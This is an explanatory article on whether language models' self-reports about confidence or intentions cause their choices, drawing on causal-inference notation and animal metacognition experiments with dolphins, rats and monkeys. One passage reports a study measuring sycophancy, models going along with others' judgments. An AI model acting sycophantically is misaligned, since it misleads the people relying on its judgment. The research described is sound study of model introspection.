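# Testing whether language model self-reports control behavior

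## What it means for a self-report to control a choice

A self-report is a statement that a language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes about its own knowledge, confidence, preferences, traits or future conduct. For example, a model may say that it is 90 percent sure of an answer or that it would turn down a risky bet. It is an open question whether self-reports help cause a model's choices or only accompany them. The answer matters in practice because a developer who trains a model to express more doubt may expect it to become more careful. If self-reports only accompany choices, that training will change what the model says without making it more careful.

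How a language model works limits the ways a self-report can affect a choice. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, which develops Claude, puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters in its *Glossary*. The context window is the text the model can draw on while producing the next token, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Between reading and writing, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in a brain. The weights are a separate set of numbers that determine how the model computes its activations from the text. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning, further training on additional data, changes them again.

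### Accuracy, grounding and effect

Suppose a model writes that it is unsure of an answer and then abstains when given the option. We can ask whether the report was accurate (whether the model really lacked the answer), whether the report depended on the state it described, and whether the report contributed to the abstention. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, though they are easy to confuse.

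A self-report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey calls a report grounded if it would have changed had the internal state been different. A consistent report is not necessarily grounded. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves very consistently, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 between two halves of their answers (1 would be perfect agreement), but that the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them.

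Ungrounded self-reports probably come from imitating human accounts in the training data. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think imitation of the many similar human accounts in the training data is by far the most likely explanation. They found a report about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, more credible. At a low setting, Gemini judged its temperature to be "relatively low" from the consistency of its own replies. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the report. Lindsey's definition would exclude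 this case because it requires the causal chain to stay inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written.

A self-report controls a choice when it affects what the model chooses, which is a separate question from that disagreement about what produces the report. A self-report could be accurate and well grounded without affecting the choice, just as a dashboard warning light depends on the engine's temperature but does nothing to slow the car. A report can also control a choice without describing any state of the model. For example, an experimenter can type "I am unsure" into the model's side of a conversation, and if the model then abstains because of those words, the report has controlled the choice.

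A self-report also differs from the information behind it. Comșa and Shanahan quote the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a system representing its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information for "online behavioural control". A model could meet that definition without reporting anything. If it does say "I am unsure", an internal signal of doubt might cause both that sentence and its decision to abstain, without the sentence affecting the decision. This would be metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using the result to guide behavior, but the self-report would not control the choice.

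### Three causal structures behind the same agreement

A model's words and choices agree well when it mostly abstains after saying "unsure" and mostly answers after saying "sure". At least three causal structures would produce this agreement.

- The report causes the choice: internal state → report → choice.
- An internal state causes both: report ← internal state → choice.
- The prompt or the training data cause each separately: report ← prompt or training → choice.

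When a self-report is a cause of the model's choice, the word "unsure" becomes part of the context and makes the model more likely to abstain when it later chooses whether to answer. Removing the word from the context therefore prevents some of the abstentions.

If an internal state causes both a model's self-report and its choice, removing the report will not change the choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. The study collected verbal confidence, the confidence a model states when asked, in a separate run in which the model saw the question, the answer options and its own previous answer. This stated confidence helped predict whether the model abstained from answering, even after accounting for the probability the model assigned to its answer. Confidence stated in a separate run cannot have prompted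 the abstention, so the two must share a cause. The paper infers that this cause is an internal self-assessment, but it could also be features of the question, which appeared in both runs.

A prompt or training could produce both the self-report and the choice, without the report affecting the choice. An instruction such as "this is a medical setting, be careful" could separately make a model write humble sentences and decline more often, whether or not it knows the answer. Fine-tuning could do the same if some examples taught hedged language about law and others taught declining legal questions. For this reason, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires an introspective report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Otherwise the model may just be predicting its own behavior from the question, as an outsider could.

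*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) provides direct evidence that prompts affect self-reports. A tool description that hinted at relief led models to report feeling better. The shift persisted in Gemini and Grok even when the prompt told them to ignore such language and report only on task outcomes. The paper leaves open whether the wording changed only the report or also some real internal state, as a sugar pill may reduce pain. If it also changed a state, the prompt acts through that state, and the two structures are no longer clearly distinct.

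A model's self-report and its choice can agree without either affecting the other, because both may depend on the same internal state or on the same prompt or training history. Only a shared internal state requires the model to monitor itself.

The causal structure can also differ between tasks within a single model. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested this for the reasoning steps that models write before an answer. When they replaced the written steps of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with random ones, its accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 at multiplication but only from 0.998 to 0.994 at addition. A wrong hint in the instructions had the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy at addition to 0.826 and leaving multiplication unharmed. The written steps therefore had a large effect on the multiplication answers and very little on the addition answers. Fu and colleagues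 also expect both the instructions and the steps to have some influence on every task, because each new token can depend on all the text before it. If self-reports behave like reasoning steps, it makes sense to ask how large a report's effect is on a given task.

### Why the report must be in the context

A report in one conversation cannot cause a choice in another. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes text generation as a causal model in which each new token depends only on the text so far, the model and random noise. Two conversations with the same model share its fixed weights and any text and settings the experimenter repeats, but none of these contains the report.

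Commercial systems keep conversations separate by default. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the interface is stateless, so the programmer has to send the whole conversation with every request. With a newer option, Anthropic stores the conversation for a short time instead. A report reaches a later conversation only if somebody carries it across. A developer could fine-tune a model on its old transcripts, for example, and ChatGPT can use information from past chats in new ones, as OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains. An experimenter who wants separate conversations has to switch such features off.

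When a self-report predicts behavior in a separate conversation, the report and the behavior share a common cause. The report may be very useful for forecasting, but it does not control that behavior.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific behavior, then gave each model a task that measured the behavior, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. For sycophancy, here the tendency to go along with others' judgments, the correlation between stated intention and behavior was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. For honesty, measured by how models state and revise their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The honesty result suggests that something in the model causes both the self-report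 and the behavior, though Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behavior.

In the sycophancy result, the link between self-report and behavior vanished when the questionnaire was moved to another conversation. That move removed the questions as well as the answers, so the questions alone may have produced the link. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a prompt asking a model to evaluate a policy acts as a weak instruction to follow it, and that this can shift both the self-report and the behavior. A self-report has to be in the context to control a choice, but its presence there isn't enough to show that it does.

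### The effect of a report

What would show it is setting the report and watching the choice. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, sets out the standard notation. P(abstain | says unsure) is the share of abstentions among the cases where the model happened to say "unsure". P(abstain | do(says unsure)) is the share there would be if someone made the report "unsure" in every case, whatever the model would have said by itself. The effect of the report is then

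P(abstain | do(says unsure)) − P(abstain | do(says sure)).

The "do" stands for an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as "breaking the arrows" that point into it, while every other causal process continues unchanged. A drug trial does this by assigning the medicine with a coin flip, so that wealth and education no longer influence who takes it. Experimenters can intervene on a language model's self-report by writing the report themselves, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier replies that the model never produced.

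The observed difference can be far from the effect, as in this invented example. A model is asked 100 questions, and for each one it first says whether it is sure and then chooses whether to abstain. It says "unsure" on 40 questions and abstains on 32 of them, a rate of 0.80. It says "sure" on the other 60 and abstains on 6, or 0.10. The observed difference is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Suppose first that only the report affects the choice. The model then has a 0.80 chance of abstaining on any question that follows the word "unsure" and a 0.10 chance on any that follows "sure". Writing "unsure" before all 100 questions would give 80 abstentions and writing "sure" would give 10, so the effect of the report is the full 0.70.

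Now suppose that the model has an internal state of doubt on exactly the 40 questions where it said "unsure", and that only this doubt affects whether it abstains. The model then abstains on 32 of those 40 questions and on 6 of the other 60, whichever word the experimenter writes. The total is 38 abstentions either way, so the word has no effect. The result would be the same if a feature of the prompt, or a habit from training, produced the word and the abstention separately.

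Both doubt and the reported word can affect whether a model abstains. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are doubtful, and that every question has a 0.10 baseline chance of abstention, to which doubt adds 0.40 and the word "unsure" adds 0.30. If the word is "unsure" on every question, the model is expected to abstain on 40 × 0.80 = 32 of the doubtful questions and 60 × 0.40 = 24 of the rest, for a total of 56. If the word is "sure" on every question, the expected total is 40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.10 = 26. The effect of the word is therefore (56 − 26) / 100 = 0.30.

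| What moves the choice | Abstentions with "unsure" on all 100 | Abstentions with "sure" on all 100 | Effect of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 80 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Doubt and the report together | 56 | 26 | 0.30 |
| Doubt alone, or prompt or training alone | 38 | 38 | 0 |

All of these models would have produced the same 100 observed answers. Depending on how the 0.70 is divided between doubt and the word "unsure", the effect of the word could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70. This range assumes that doubt and the word both push towards abstention and that their contributions add up. Without those assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.86, because nobody observed what the model would have done on the 60 "sure" questions after the word "unsure", or on the other 40 after "sure".

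The usual way to deal with a common cause is to compare cases in which that cause is the same. If doubt explains the whole correlation, then among the doubtful questions alone the report should no longer predict abstention. Philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach, say that the common cause "screens off" the correlation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out the idea formally. The example doesn't allow this comparison, because no two questions share the same state and differ in the report. Real data may contain such pairs, but the state is hidden and researchers have only stand-ins for it. Pearl's general principle is that associations alone never establish a causal claim, which always requires some untested causal assumption as well.

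Interventions also rely on assumptions. A model may respond differently to a planted report than to one it wrote itself, and changing the model's activations may alter the report without acting through the state it describes.

Animal research may offer useful methods because animals cannot describe what they know. A psychologist who wants to learn whether a monkey can tell that it has forgotten something has to infer this from the monkey's choices. One common design sets tasks of varying difficulty and lets the animal opt out of trials on which it is uncertain. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) draws on such designs and treats a model's output as indirect evidence instead of reading it literally. This is useful because a model that talks fluently about itself may be imitating human talk. But an opt-out test alone gives evidence only about how an internal state affects a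 choice. To learn whether a self-report also affects the choice, an experimenter has to include the report in the test and vary it.

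## How animals are tested for knowing what they know

In 1995, the psychologist David Smith and his team published the first opt-out experiment on an animal, a single bottlenose dolphin. Later experimenters tested rats, pigeons, monkeys and apes, and they introduced most of their new designs to rule out an explanation that an earlier design had left open.

### Skipping hard trials

A dolphin named Natua heard a tone on each trial and had to classify it as high or low. The high tone was always 2,100 hertz, and the low tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz (Smith, Jackson and Church, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, 2019). Natua earned a fish for a correct answer. He could also skip the trial by making a third response, which earned no fish but made the next trial easy.

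Natua had trouble only with tones very close to the high one. His answers switched from mostly "low" to mostly "high" at about 2,080 hertz, and he skipped most often near 2,085. People do the same at the limit of their hearing, according to *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition*, a retrospective on the experiment.

If Natua had skipped at random or out of boredom, he would have skipped easy tones as often as hard ones. Wanting the reward doesn't explain the skipping well either, because skipping brought no fish until he had answered another trial. But the hard tones always came from the same narrow band of pitches, so he could have learned to skip that band without any sense of doubt.

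On some trials, Natua also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Smith's team asked observers who did not know the pitch to rate these behaviors. The ratings largely reflected a single factor, hesitation, which rose and fell with pitch as his skipping did.

### Comparing chosen with forced trials

An animal that skips hard problems may know only that problems of that kind tend to go badly. To test whether it can pick out the individual trials it would fail, experimenters add forced trials, which it has to answer. They compare its accuracy on these with its accuracy on chosen trials, which it answered when it could have declined. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, call the difference the chosen-forced advantage. They use it together with the opt-out rate, which is how much more often the animal declines the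 hardest trials than the easiest.

The reasoning behind the comparison is simple arithmetic. Let d be the share of trials the animal declines when it can. Forced trials mix the trials it would have taken with those it would have declined, so

accuracy on forced trials = (1 − d) × accuracy on chosen trials + d × accuracy on the trials it would have declined.

It follows that

chosen-forced advantage = d × (accuracy on chosen trials − accuracy on the trials it would have declined).

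The advantage is positive only if the animal would have done worse on the trials it declined than on the trials it accepted. In an invented example, an animal faces 100 equally hard trials with two possible answers. It has a good impression on 60 of them and gets 90 percent of those right, and on the other 40 it can only guess. Its forced accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74. If it declines the 40 trials on which it would guess, its chosen accuracy is 0.90, but if it declines 40 trials at random, its chosen accuracy stays at 0.74 and the advantage is zero.

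*Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes how Foote and Crystal used this comparison with rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise that was either short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). It then poked its nose into one of two lit openings. One led to a test, in which the rat pressed one lever for "short" and another for "long". The other skipped the test. On forced trials, only the opening that led to the test was lit. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining the test always earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell as the noise approached the boundary, and it fell further on forced trials than on chosen ones.

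These rewards gave the rats little reason to decline. A rat that guesses between two levers earns 0.5 × 6 = 3 pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining, and a rat with even a faint idea of the answer earns more by taking the test. This may be why so few rats declined. According to *metacognition in the rat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, only three of the eight rats in the experiment did so with any regularity.

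The critique also points to rats that rarely declined the difficult test but got it right 75 percent of the time when they could decline and just under 50 percent when they could not. Selective declining cannot explain this gap, because for accuracy to fall from 75 to 50 percent, a rat would have to decline at least a third of the difficult trials, even if it would have failed every one of them. Something else about the forced trials must have lowered these rats' accuracy, perhaps surprise at the missing option. The chosen-forced comparison is valid only if removing the option to decline does not otherwise affect the animal's performance.

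Crystal himself no longer regards the experiment as evidence of metacognition, because a simulation without any self-monitoring later reproduced both of its main results.

### Deciding before the test appears

Memory tasks make it harder for an animal to rely on what it sees or hears, because the source of a trial's difficulty is no longer in front of it. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) reviews the first such study of rhesus monkeys, which Smith's team ran in 1998. The monkeys saw a list of pictures one at a time and then judged whether a test picture had been on it. They remembered the first and last pictures best, and they declined to answer most often when the test picture came from the middle of the list. A picture's appearance does not reveal its place in the list, so the monkeys could not have learned when to decline from appearance alone.

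In most opt-out tasks, however, the animal sees the test and the option to decline at the same time. If no answer attracts it strongly, it may decline by default, without judging its own memory. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call this explanation "response competition".

In 2001, Robert Hampton had rhesus monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it, so their choice could not be a reaction to the test pictures. A monkey studied a picture on a touchscreen, and the picture then disappeared for a delay. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey next chose between two symbols, one to take the test and one to decline it. On the remaining third, it had to take the test. The test showed four pictures, and the monkey had to touch the one it had studied. A correct choice earned a preferred food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining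 the test always earned a less preferred food. The monkeys were significantly more accurate when they chose the test than when they had to take it. According to Crystal, psychologists came to see this design as "the gold standard" for documenting metacognition in animals.

Hampton also varied the delay. The monkeys rarely declined the test after short delays and declined more often after long ones, when they were more likely to have forgotten the picture. They could have simply learned to decline after a long wait, but then they would do no better on chosen than on forced trials with the same delay, because the trials they declined would be no harder than the ones they took. Crystal shows results from one monkey whose advantage on chosen trials was largest at the longer delays. Smith and colleagues point out that monkeys sometimes took the test even after long delays and did well on it.

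The monkeys might still have learned to decline after something that disturbed their memory during the delay, such as a noise or a bout of grooming. Hampton therefore included occasional trials with no picture to study. Noises and grooming should be no more common on these trials, but the monkeys had nothing to remember. They declined these trials significantly more often than normal ones, which Templer takes to show that the absence of a memory guided the choice.

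A monkey might decline a trial without a picture simply because the trial looks unusual. Templer tested six rhesus monkeys on a task closer to foraging. An experimenter hid food in one of four places while the monkey watched. After a delay, the monkey could either choose a place or decline and take a less preferred but certain reward. The monkeys were more accurate when they could decline than when they could not. Templer then tried two changes that made the location harder to remember and one that made it easier. The monkeys declined more often when the location was harder to remember and less often when it was easier. If they had been declining whenever something seemed odd, they should have declined more often after all three changes.

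Shortening the delay without warning can improve a monkey's memory at the time of the test without changing how it studied the location. A monkey that knew the delay would be short might study differently. Templer also kept training brief, so that the monkeys had fewer chances to learn which situations led to poor rewards. But the option to decline was available at the same time as the four locations, so this experiment, unlike Hampton's, did not rule out response competition.

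### Bets, transfer and hints

Another way to avoid response competition is to ask for the confidence judgment after the answer. In 2007, Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures one at a time, then a set of nine that included one of the six. The monkey touched the picture it thought it had seen and, before learning whether it was right, chose between two betting symbols. The high-risk symbol won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. The low-risk symbol won one token either way. The monkey could exchange tokens for food.

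If p is the chance that the answer is right, the high-risk bet is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average. This is more than the one certain token when p is above two thirds, so to bet well, a monkey has to tell answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. The monkeys chose the high-risk symbol more often after correct answers than after errors, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an arctic fox.

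The experiment was influential because of the monkeys' earlier training. They had learned to bet on perceptual tasks, in which they judged what was on the screen. Kornell, Son and Terrace report in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* that this skill carried over to memory tasks. This is a transfer test, a test of whether an animal uses a learned response correctly in a new task without retraining. A monkey that had only learned which perceptual stimuli were risky would have had no basis for betting on its memory of pictures.

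A monkey whose betting transfers to a new task may still be relying on a cue present in both tasks. For example, it may take longer to answer when it is about to be wrong, and it could learn to bet low after any slow answer. Such cues are available when the monkey bets after answering. Hampton's monkeys decided before responding to the test, so they could not use these cues, and each design therefore answers an objection to the other.

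In a second experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Asking for a hint is a different response to doubt from declining, because the animal still answers the problem.

Apes and monkeys also look for missing information with little or no training. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus monkeys all look more often when they have not seen where the food went.

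The animals might search until they see food, and not search if they have already seen it. Subias and colleagues cite evidence against this from apes that could locate food by sound. When the experimenter shook the right tube so that the food rattled, these apes looked inside less often, although they had not seen any food. Response competition is a possible explanation here too, since an animal with no favorite tube may look around because nothing else attracts it. If so, a more attractive reward should make animals grab a tube at once instead of looking first, but apes and macaques did not do this when experimenters varied the reward.

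*Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* went furthest in removing the effect of practice by giving each of 120 monkeys a single trial. Monkeys that saw where the food was hidden tended to search the correct location, while those whose view was blocked tended to go to a central spot from which they could check both possible locations. A monkey cannot learn the rewards of a task from one trial, though it may have learned to look for hidden food long before the experiment.

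### Waiting as a measure of confidence

An animal that declines a test gives no answer, so the experimenter cannot know whether it would have been right. Bets solve this problem but usually offer only two levels of confidence. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and his team measured how long a rat was willing to wait for a reward it might not get, a measure that can take any value. Lak, Costa and colleagues developed the method further with 10 rats in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (2014).

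Each rat sniffed a mixture of two odors and went to a port on its left or right, depending on which odor was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. If the rat chose correctly, water arrived after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it chose incorrectly, no water came and no signal marked the error, so the rat had to decide when to give up and start a new trial. On 10 to 15 percent of the trials, the experimenters withheld the water after a correct choice to measure how long the rat would wait.

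Lak and colleagues worked out how long a rat should wait to earn the most water. Let C be its confidence, meaning the probability that its choice was right. As time passes without water, the choice looks less likely to have been right, because water would probably have come by now. The rat should leave when the rate at which it can expect water falls below κ, the average rate it could earn by moving on. With delays that follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, the best waiting time is

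t = τ × ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − κτ) / (κτ) ].

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. Suppose a rat can earn one reward every 7.5 seconds by moving on, so κτ = 0.2. It should wait 2.1 seconds if its confidence is 0.5, 3.4 seconds if it is 0.7, and 5.4 seconds if it is 0.9. If its confidence is below 0.2, it should leave at once.

Longer waits for easier mixtures would not prove much, because a rat could learn a suitable waiting time for each smell. The errors are more informative. In the model, a rat forms an imprecise impression of the mixture and goes left or right depending on whether the impression is above or below 50 percent. Its confidence depends on how far the impression is from 50 percent. When a rat gets an easy mixture wrong, its impression is usually just on the wrong side of 50 percent, so its confidence should be low. The table shows this for impressions that scatter around the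 true percentage with an illustrative standard deviation of 10 points.

| Share of the stronger odor | Average distance from 50 after a correct choice | Average distance from 50 after an error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 80% | 30.0 points | 2.8 points |

With an easier mixture, a rat should therefore wait longer after a correct choice and less time after an error. The 10 rats showed both effects. *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, 2010) describes a matching result from the 2008 experiment, in which rats that had made an error were more likely to give up waiting when the mixture was easier. A rat that had only learned a waiting time for each mixture would wait equally long whether its choice was correct or wrong.

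The result shows that the waiting time depended on something that varied inside the rat from trial to trial, but not that one part of the brain was monitoring another. In the model, the same impression of the smell determines both the choice and the confidence, and the only extra step for confidence is measuring how far that impression is from the boundary.

### Inactivating a brain region

If choice and confidence depend on exactly the same brain circuits, an experimenter should not be able to disrupt one and spare the other. Lak and colleagues tested this by inactivating the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals evaluate expected outcomes. They chose it because the 2008 study had found neurons there whose activity tracked confidence. With the region inactivated, the rats sorted odors as accurately as before, but their waiting times predicted less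 reliably whether they were right.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between confidence and waiting, but it is not clear what the inactivation changed. It could have removed the confidence signal, or left the signal intact but kept it from influencing the decision to wait. The region may also have a broader role in timing. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, trained mice to respond to a change in a sound whose reliability as a sign of reward varied. The mice waited longer before responding when the sound was less reliable. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment and made lapses more common. The region might therefore help rodents adapt their waiting to many kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about external signals.

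Studies of monkeys suggest the same thing as the rat study. Subias and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers impaired the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobe. The monkeys' judgments about their memory or perception then no longer matched the memory or perception itself. They knew the answer but behaved as if they did not.

### Which animals pass

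Subias and colleagues see a consensus that great apes and some macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Hampton (2019) writes more cautiously that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive". Crystal thinks declaring a consensus will not settle the matter as long as simpler models can produce the same results.

The evidence on capuchins, a group of South American monkeys, is mixed. They performed less convincingly than rhesus monkeys on the tube task, and their results were equivocal on a memory test they could decline. But Subias and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which capuchins expressed confidence accurately, using a design without response competition. An animal's success may depend as much on the test as on its species.

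Early studies with three pigeons found no metacognition, but later studies with different tasks found some, according to *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*. That pilot study found that four rats did not look for information in advance when they needed it, although rats had passed opt-out and waiting tests. Four animals are too few to show that rats in general lack the ability, so the study's conclusion is limited to the task it used.

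Small samples are common in this field. Qu and colleagues combined 11 papers on pigeons, rats, crows and bees, and the pigeon and rat studies often had only two to seven subjects. They had to leave out the dolphin Natua because no statistical test can estimate variation within a species from one animal. Experimenters usually compensate for small samples by running thousands of trials on each animal. The trials show precisely what those animals did, but after so much practice it is harder to tell whether they were monitoring themselves or had learned the task.

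### No separate report to vary

In all these experiments, the response that reveals the animal's confidence is also the choice it makes. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* suggests that declining a test may be "functionally equivalent" to a person saying "I do not remember". This is a good way to learn what the monkey remembers. But a person who says "I do not remember" can still take the test, so we can ask whether saying it made them less likely to. We can't ask this about the monkey, because declining is both its report and its choice.

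The animal's internal state therefore leads to a choice, with no separate report between them or alongside. The same is true of bets, because choosing the high-risk symbol commits the animal to the risk, and of waiting, because the time a rat waits is the behavior itself. An experimenter cannot set the report and then watch the choice, because the two are one response. This problem also applies to the brain studies, which change the internal state, or how the animal uses it, and then observe a choice.

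Subias and colleagues describe experiments with chimpanzees that had learned to use symbols. When asked to name an item in an opaque box, the chimpanzees looked inside first if they did not know what it was. The evidence for doubt came from this looking, because they used the symbols to name the item, not to report doubt.

Natua's hesitation may be the closest thing to a separate report. He could waggle his head and slow down without skipping the trial, and the longer he wavered, the more likely he was to skip, according to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*. His doubt may have caused both the hesitation and the skipping, or he may have noticed his own slowness and skipped because of it. To find out which, researchers would have had to make Natua hesitate over an easy tone and see whether he skipped it.

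## Can learned cues explain the animal results?

An animal that skips hard trials may only have learned which tones, pictures or delays tend to lead to failure. An associative cue is any observable feature of the stimulus, the situation or the animal's own behavior that the animal has learned to link with success or failure. If such cues can explain all the results, the results do not show that animals monitor their own minds. This objection became stronger in 2008, when David Smith's team, which had run the first opt-out experiment, published simulations that cast doubt on much of the field, including the team's own work.

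### Four explanations for the same choice

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sorts the possible explanations into four classes.

- Environmental cues are features of the stimulus or the setting, such as a pitch, a long delay or a noise in the room. If the animal still chooses well after the experimenter changes a feature, that feature was not guiding it.
- Behavioral cues come from the animal's own conduct, such as looking back and forth between two answers or responding slowly. An experimenter can prevent most of them by asking for the decision before the test appears.
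- Response competition, or declining by default when no answer attracts the animal, disappears if the answers and the option to decline come at different times.
- Introspection means that the animal responds to a private state, such as uncertainty or a weak memory. Hampton thinks researchers can infer it only by excluding the alternatives.

For Hampton, the important distinction is between public information, which an observer could also use, and private information. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The friend can predict this about as well as she can, because both know her training. But if the friend asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to check her own memory, which nobody else can do.

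Hampton applied the scheme to the best-known experiments. The table gives his verdict on each alternative to introspection, which remained possible in every case.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioral cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin skipping tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys declining tests on picture lists (1998) | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
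| Monkeys declining before a memory test (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes (2001 and 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats declining a test of duration (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys betting after they answered (2007) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

One monkey in the 1998 experiment shows why behavioral cues matter. Both monkeys, Abel and Baker, declined most often when the test picture had not been on the list. Abel did poorly on these trials, so declining them made sense, but Baker did well on them. Hampton suggests looking at how long Baker took to respond. If Baker was slow to reject a new picture even when he was right, he may have learned to decline whenever he was slow.

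Hampton's own 2001 experiment is the only one for which he considered no alternative to introspection likely. He still calls the case for introspection tentative, because his list of alternatives may be incomplete. For example, a monkey might decline the test because it notices from its posture or level of arousal that it is inattentive. But these monkeys also declined when there had been no picture to study, so this explanation would require the picture itself to trigger the attentive state.

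### How learned payoffs produce both signatures

The two classic signs of metacognition are that an animal opts out more often on harder trials and that it is more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take. A short calculation shows that an animal could produce both just by learning how much reward each response tends to bring.

Suppose the animal has to judge whether a stimulus s lies above or below a boundary at 0. Its senses are imprecise, so it perceives

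x = s + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. All values of s are equally common. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and opting out always earns 0.6.

Over many trials, the animal learns the average reward for each response after each percept. When it perceives x, the true stimulus is above 0 with probability Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The average reward for the better of the two answers is therefore Φ(|x|), which is 0.84 for a percept 1 unit from the boundary and 0.54 for a percept 0.1 units from it. The animal chooses the response with the highest average reward, so it opts out when Φ(|x|) is below 0.6, which happens when |x| is below 0.253.

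The probability that it opts out on a given stimulus is

P(opt out | s) = Φ(0.253 − s) − Φ(−0.253 − s).

The probability of opting out is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 at the boundary, where s = 0, and 0.040 − 0.012 = 0.028 at s = 2, an easy stimulus. The animal therefore shows the first sign, since it opts out on about 20 percent of the hardest trials and about 3 percent of the easy ones.

The second sign appears, for example, when s = 1. On a forced trial, the animal answers correctly if x is above 0 (probability Φ(1) = 0.84). When it can opt out, it answers correctly if x is above 0.253 (probability 0.772), answers wrongly if x is below −0.253 (probability 0.105) and opts out otherwise. Its accuracy on the trials it answers is then 0.772 / (0.772 + 0.105) = 0.88.

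| Stimulus s | Opts out | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 84% | 88% |
| 2 | 3% | 98% | 99% |

The animal does better on chosen trials, even though the stimulus is the same on every trial within a row, because noise that moves a percept towards the boundary, or just past it, makes both an error and opting out more likely. On the trials it declines at s = 1, it would have been right only 56 percent of the time. The animal only needs to have learned that answering brings little reward after percepts near 0. It does not need to know that its senses are noisy or estimate its chances of success.

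### Fitting the models to data

Smith's team reached the same conclusion in 2008 by simulating the experiment in which rats judged whether a noise was short or long. Their model places durations on a scale of 71 steps and gives each response a strength. The strength of "short" is highest at the shortest duration and falls with distance from it, as e^(−0.098 × number of steps). The strength of "long" falls in the same way from the longest duration. Opting out has a constant strength of 0.110 because it always earns the same food. The strengths of "short" and "long" drop below 0.110 about 22.5 steps from their respective ends of the scale, so the simulated rat opts out when it perceives a duration between about step 23.5 and step 48.5.

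The target was a simulated rat that recognized an uncertain region from step 23 to step 49. The response-strength model reproduced the rat's choices with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. Two runs of the simulated rat differed by 0.5 points, so the fit was about as close as possible.

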